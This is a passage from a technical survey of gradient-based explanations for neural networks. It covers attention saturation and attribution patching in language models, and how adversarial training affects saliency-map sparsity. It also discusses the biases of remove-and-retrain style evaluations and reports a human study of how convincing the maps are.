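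To test the role of normalisation, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained vision transformers on Imagenette with and without softmax. With softmax, attention maps with lower entropy were more sensitive to perturbations. The models without softmax used kernelised attention, which applies a simple function to the keys and queries, multiplies the results, and does not make the weights add up to 1. With GELU as the function, a higher learning rate made attention maps more stable. This result depended strongly on the choice of function, so removing the normalisation is not enough by itself. Removing it also requires training a new model, because the pretrained weights no longer fit.

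### Tests on language models

Researchers can check gradient explanations by intervening on a model. In activation patching, they replace one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient. This is input times gradient with the other prompt as the baseline.

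Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared gradient estimates with the actual effects of replacing components in language models including Pythia-12B. The gradient estimate missed many important components, especially keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. This is the error saturation predicts. To correct this, they recomputed the softmax after the replacement and used the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the two-token example, this gives the correct change of −10 instead of −0.05. In their example from Pythia-12B, recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement on attention components. Other errors arose when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled.

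A selection gradient can also vanish without saturation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025) proved that it becomes small when all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally to the output. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 and identical values, then gₜ = f for both, and the second term of the gradient is zero. Removing attention to either token doesn't change the output because the other compensates, but removing attention to both would. They found such cases in every input they examined.

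One method changes the gradient calculation in three ways. It computes the softmax derivative as if the scores were closer together, and it treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, because the ordinary gradient counts that input twice. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but input times gradient gives 360. This double counting can change how inputs are ranked, because different routes through a network contain different numbers of products.

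Edin and colleagues then removed each change in turn. They measured how much the prediction changed after deleting the top-ranked tokens, where higher is better, and after keeping only those tokens, where lower is better. Averaging their results over five language models and six datasets gives:

| Method | Change after deleting top tokens | Change after keeping only top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
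| Full method | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the normalisation change | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax change contributed least, so saturation probably does not explain most of the errors in these token rankings. The test is incomplete because the change only halves the gap between scores, which can leave the softmax saturated. For example, a gap of 8 becomes 4, where s₁s₂ is still only 0.018.

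The two studies are compatible if the question is which tokens matter. A selected token still has a large gradient through its content, so it can rank highly even when the selection gradient is missing. The missing gradient matters more when the question is which keys and queries directed attention to that token.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also found errors outside attention. They trained a ranking of a model's components directly, by optimising the model's performance when it keeps only the top-ranked ones. This ranking clearly outperformed gradient methods on a benchmark that tests rankings by intervention. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from it mainly on multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the layers between attention layers, rather than on attention heads. Rankings from replacing components one at a time were closer to the trained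 ranking. These tests treated each head as a unit, so they could not show whether the gradient missed keys and queries inside it.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) attributes another failure to redundancy between layers. In four-layer transformers trained to sort or reverse short sequences, gradient attribution could overlook the components responsible for generalising to longer ones. A method that considers one change at a time can miss the importance of redundant layers, as it can with Edin and colleagues' identical tokens, even if no softmax is saturated.

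## Adversarial training and tests on image classifiers

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a nearby one that raises the loss, so it changes the problem that training solves as well as the solution it reaches. For linear models, we can work out its exact effect on the gradient. For ReLU networks the theory is incomplete, but in experiments adversarially trained (robust) networks consistently have sparser gradients, and on BlockMNIST they show less feature leakage. Whether these gradients also explain their models better depends on the test, and the main test has serious weaknesses.

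### The budget as a penalty on the weights

Suppose an attacker can change each input coordinate by at most ε, which is called an L-infinity budget. Against a linear model with score w·x, the worst attack moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts. For an example with label y, this lowers the correctly signed score y w·x by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so adversarial training with the logistic loss minimises

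log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

The budget therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the weights. Unlike weight decay, this penalty is inside the loss, so it matters most for examples with low scores.

Take the earlier case of a single training example, (1, 2), with a positive label. If gradient descent starts from zero, its first step makes both weights positive. While both stay positive, each later step adds a multiple of (1 − ε, 2 − ε). After long training, this gives:

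| Budget ε | Importance of x₁ relative to x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| at least 1 but below 2 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the attacker can erase x₁ completely, and x₁ disappears from the explanation.

A Euclidean (L2) budget subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from the score instead. All weight vectors of the same length lose the same amount, so the maximum-margin direction doesn't change as long as the budget is smaller than the margin. Adversarial training with an L2 budget should therefore not change a linear model's final explanation, although it does change the explanations of ReLU networks.

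### From weights to gradients

In a nonlinear network, a small L-infinity attack can change the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They let the numbers of examples and neurons grow while the budget ε and the weight decay λ shrink to zero at related rates. A subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

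average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f].

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, that computes f up to a constant. For a linear model, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. L1 penalties favour solutions with many zeros, which is how Lunk and colleagues explain sparse gradient maps.

The theorem applies less to ordinary classifiers than this suggests. It assumes that the data have positive density throughout the input region, which rules out off-data directions. Under that assumption, at most one function minimises the expected cross-entropy loss, because the loss is strictly convex in the score, so the gradient penalty cannot affect which minimiser is selected. It can do so under the absolute-error loss, |f(x) − y|, if both labels are equally likely in some region. Lunk and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example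 of this. The theorem also concerns networks that come very close to minimising the training objective, whether or not gradient descent finds them. That objective matches adversarial training exactly only for particular losses.

Their experiments support the prediction more directly. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the input gradients and made them sparser. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gradient map was noisy after ordinary training but sparse after adversarial training, even with small budgets.

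### Responding to one feature at a time

The ten-coordinate dataset shows how robustness can remove feature leakage. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, +1 or −1, and ordinary training produces a network that depends only on the sum of the five informative coordinates.

With a budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower all five coordinates at once and take the total from 1 to −0.75. Raising them instead takes a negative example from −1 to 0.75. No network that depends only on the total can resist these attacks when the budget is 0.2 or more.

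The earlier alternative, with separate neurons for each coordinate, can. Consider

f(x) = Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.35)],

where j runs over the first five coordinates. At (1, 0, 0, …) the score is 0.65. The worst attack lowers it to 0.30, because the four absent features cannot get past the threshold. By ignoring features that are absent from the input, the network reduces the number of coordinates through which an attacker can change its score.

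This also explains why an L2 budget can matter for ReLU networks. The Euclidean distance from an example to the nearest point where the score is zero is 0.45 for the network that uses the total and 0.65 for the network with separate neurons. A linear model cannot ignore absent features in this way.

Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on this dataset with a budget of 0.35, and its gradient clearly singled out the signal coordinate. They conjectured that for budgets close to 0.5, a network with one pair of neurons per coordinate has the largest robust margin, and proved that this network's gradient is non-zero only at the signal, but they did not prove that training must produce this result. At a budget of 0.5 the task becomes impossible, since an attacker can move both (1, 0, …) and (0, −1, …) to (0.5, −0.5, …).

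The exact network in the conjecture cannot be right for five coordinates. Its neurons switch on at 1/3, so with a budget above 0.4 the four absent features can together outweigh the signal. Raising the threshold would fix this without changing which coordinate the gradient highlights. In a trained network with 50,000 neurons, the neurons with large output weights mostly pointed along single coordinates, and most biases were negative. Both results fit the general form of the conjecture.

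### DiffROAR

In natural images, we usually don't know which pixels carry the label. Shah and colleagues therefore measured how much a new network could learn from the pixels that a gradient ranks highest, compared with those it ranks lowest. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends an earlier test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
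2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
4. Subtract the bottom-k accuracy from the top-k accuracy.

A positive score means that the highest-ranked pixels contain more usable information about the class. A random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each value of k and found:

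| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | two-hidden-layer MLP | positive at every k below 100% | positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | two-hidden-layer MLP | about the same as a random ranking for most k | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% | mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% | mostly positive |

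On SVHN with 10% of pixels kept, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than standard ones. Larger budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets. Other architectures on CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap. With 20% of pixels kept, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while robust versions scored about 15. The results barely changed with different learning rates, momentum or weight decay during retraining.

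Without retraining, the ResNets showed a similar pattern, but standard MLPs also had positive scores. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to masked images being unlike the training data.

### What retraining measures

DiffROAR depends on the information left in the pixels, which can differ from the information the original model used. In the earlier example of two coordinates that always agree, a new model can learn the task perfectly from either one, so even a correct gradient such as (1, 0) scores zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is uninformative for redundant features like these.

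An accurate explanation can even have a negative score. Let x₁ = y + 2n and x₂ = n, where the label y and the nuisance n are each +1 or −1 independently. Every linear model that classifies these data perfectly gives x₂ the larger weight in absolute value, so its gradient ranks x₂ first. A linear model retrained on x₂ alone is right 50% of the time, and one retrained on x₁ alone can be right 75% of the time. The score is −25 points, although the gradient describes the original model exactly. The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 therefore count against using the gradients to find the most informative pixels, but they don't establish that the gradients misdescribe those networks.

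*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that a retrained network is only a surrogate, so conclusions about it may not hold for the original. Shah and colleagues rely on evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. But that evidence comes from networks trained on the same data, and retraining on masked images can force a network to use features that the original neglected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, however, considers retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the strangeness of masked images.

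#### Information in the mask

The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, and removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on these altered images can still classify them by the position of the hole, so the explanation seems to have missed the important pixels.

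Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. When the masks came from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also describes retrained networks exploiting a spurious correlation between mask and label.

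Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill doesn't matter in DiffROAR because they treat every image the same way. Replacing the zeros with Gaussian noise did not change their CIFAR-10 results. But a network may be able to recognise noisy pixels as easily as black ones, so this result doesn't rule out leakage through the mask. Subtracting the two accuracies helps when k is 50%, since the top and bottom masks are then exact complements and contain the same information. It helps less below 40%, where the scores were negative.

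Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes missing pixels harder to recognise. It estimates each one from its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for adjacent pixels and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. They ranked eight explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when a fixed value replaced the missing pixels (a correlation of −0.01), but with ROAD's estimates the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and takes less than 1% of the computing time. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which brings it closer to measuring the features that network uses.

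#### The shape of the mask

Neither approach removes the effect of how pixels cluster. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. ROAR treats a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so the rectangle would score much higher.

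Song and colleagues blurred explanation maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the model, yet Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. DiffROAR keeps pixels instead of removing them and compares two masks, so the direction of any bias is harder to predict. If robust gradients cluster around objects and standard gradients are scattered, part of the difference between their scores could come from the spatial arrangement of the pixels alone.

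### Checks with known features

Shah and colleagues answer such doubts mainly with BlockMNIST, where the location of the signal is known and no retraining is needed. They measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the half without the digit. It was much smaller for robust networks, trained with L2 budgets of 2 for the ResNet-18 and 4 for the MLP, than for standard ones.

This is good evidence that robust gradients are better at finding instance-specific features, but it does not validate the DiffROAR scores on natural images, where the causes could differ.

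Methods other than adversarial training can also reduce leakage. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) penalise the gradient of log Σ exp(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the logit of class i. This gradient is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. They reported less leakage on BlockMNIST than with a penalty on ordinary input gradients. Their penalty also discourages shifts shared by all the logits, which the usual training loss leaves undetermined, and this may also help explain why the maps look cleaner.

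### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blurred each channel with a small Gaussian filter, mixed the channels with a learned layer, and added the result to the unblurred features. They compared this with standard training and ordinary adversarial training, using L-infinity budgets of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Imagenette.

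The table gives their results for raw gradients. Sparsity ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is sparser. Output instability compares changes in the explanation with changes in the logits, and lower is better. The ROAD score is the average drop in the model's output as the explanation's highest-ranked pixels are removed, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | ROAD score |
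|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
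| Imagenette | adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Robust networks' maps changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing helped further. But by the output measure, adversarial training made explanations more brittle, meaning they could change a lot while the logits barely moved. Gaussian smoothing reversed only part of this effect, and almost none of it on CIFAR-10, so standard networks still scored better. Other filters sometimes did better than Gaussian smoothing. A median filter lowered the Fashion-MNIST score to 10.01, and a mean filter lowered the Imagenette score to 2.52, both below the scores for standard training.

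The brittleness may partly reflect how the measure works. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logits, which robust training is designed to reduce. If two networks' explanations change equally but one network's logits change half as much, that network's instability score is twice as high. The measure also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value, so the near-zero values in a sparse map can produce very large ratios.

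Bhusal and colleagues motivate their method with a bound on how fast the gradient of a single-neuron model, H(w·x), can change. The bound depends on the curvature of H and the length of w. In that model, however, the gradient is always a multiple of w, so only its length and sign can change. The ranking of input features by absolute gradient is the same wherever the gradient is non-zero.

The ROAD results are surprising after DiffROAR, because adversarial training alone changed the score for raw gradients by only −0.01, 0.03 and 0.00 on the three datasets. This suggests that much of the gap DiffROAR found reflects how informative the top-ranked pixels are for a new network, more than how well they predict the original network's behaviour. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different networks and budgets, and because a less confident model's output can't fall as far.

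#### The human study

In a study with 65 graduate students who had experience in computer vision, participants rated gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not know which network had produced each map. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, and the choices in a final side-by-side comparison were:

| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Most comprehensible map |
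|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants described the standard maps as noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. These ratings measure how convincing the maps were, not how accurately they described the networks. Participants trusted the standard networks least, even though they were about ten percentage points more accurate on both datasets. Cleaner maps could therefore lead people to trust a less accurate classifier.

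### Which mechanism explains the gap

Feature leakage is the explanation with the strongest experimental support for the difference between standard and robust gradients, because the leakage disappeared when the digit was moved to a fixed position. The ten-coordinate example also shows why robustness should reduce leakage. But leakage explains negative DiffROAR scores poorly, because it assigns gradient to features that matter in other images, which should push the score towards zero. A score below zero requires larger gradients on less informative pixels, which could come from suppressor variables or from an artefact of the masks.

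Noise from frozen starting weights seems less important in these networks. When the digit was always at the top, the bottom half showed the same pattern in every image, so the data did not vary along those pixels. Frozen weights should have produced visible noise there, but standard networks had small gradients in that half. Gradients could still point off the manifold for other reasons. In the earlier experiment with generated digits, adversarial training moved much more of the gradient onto the manifold. That result may overlap with leakage, since changing the pixels of an absent feature often makes an image unrealistic.

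Curvature better explains differences in stability. In the earlier learning-rate comparison, adversarial training made a ResNet-50's explanations much more stable, and a high learning rate alone made them even more stable. But low curvature cannot be what removes leakage, because a gradient that singles out the signal has to change from input to input. Training standard networks on BlockMNIST at several learning rates would separate the two effects if a high rate made the gradients more stable but left the leakage unchanged.

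### Explaining a different model

Robust networks may also have different gradients because they use different features. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they rely more on shape and less on texture. For example, the researchers used style transfer to change the textures in Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, while keeping most of the shapes. They then tested each network on altered versions of the images it had originally classified correctly:

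| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after changing textures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Standard, stopped early enough to underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial, smallest L-infinity budget | 79.1% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, largest L-infinity budget | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The underfitted network shows that lower accuracy alone doesn't produce a preference for shape. The robust networks' gradient maps were also sparser and followed the outlines of objects, as we would expect from accurate explanations of networks that use shape.

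A robust network's gradient is therefore not a cleaner explanation of the standard network. If a standard classifier relies on texture, a map of outlines from its robust counterpart would hide this. The robust network's explanations describe the decisions people receive only if that network is deployed, which means accepting its errors. On Caltech-256, training with the smallest perturbation budget lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and training with the largest lowered it by about 17.
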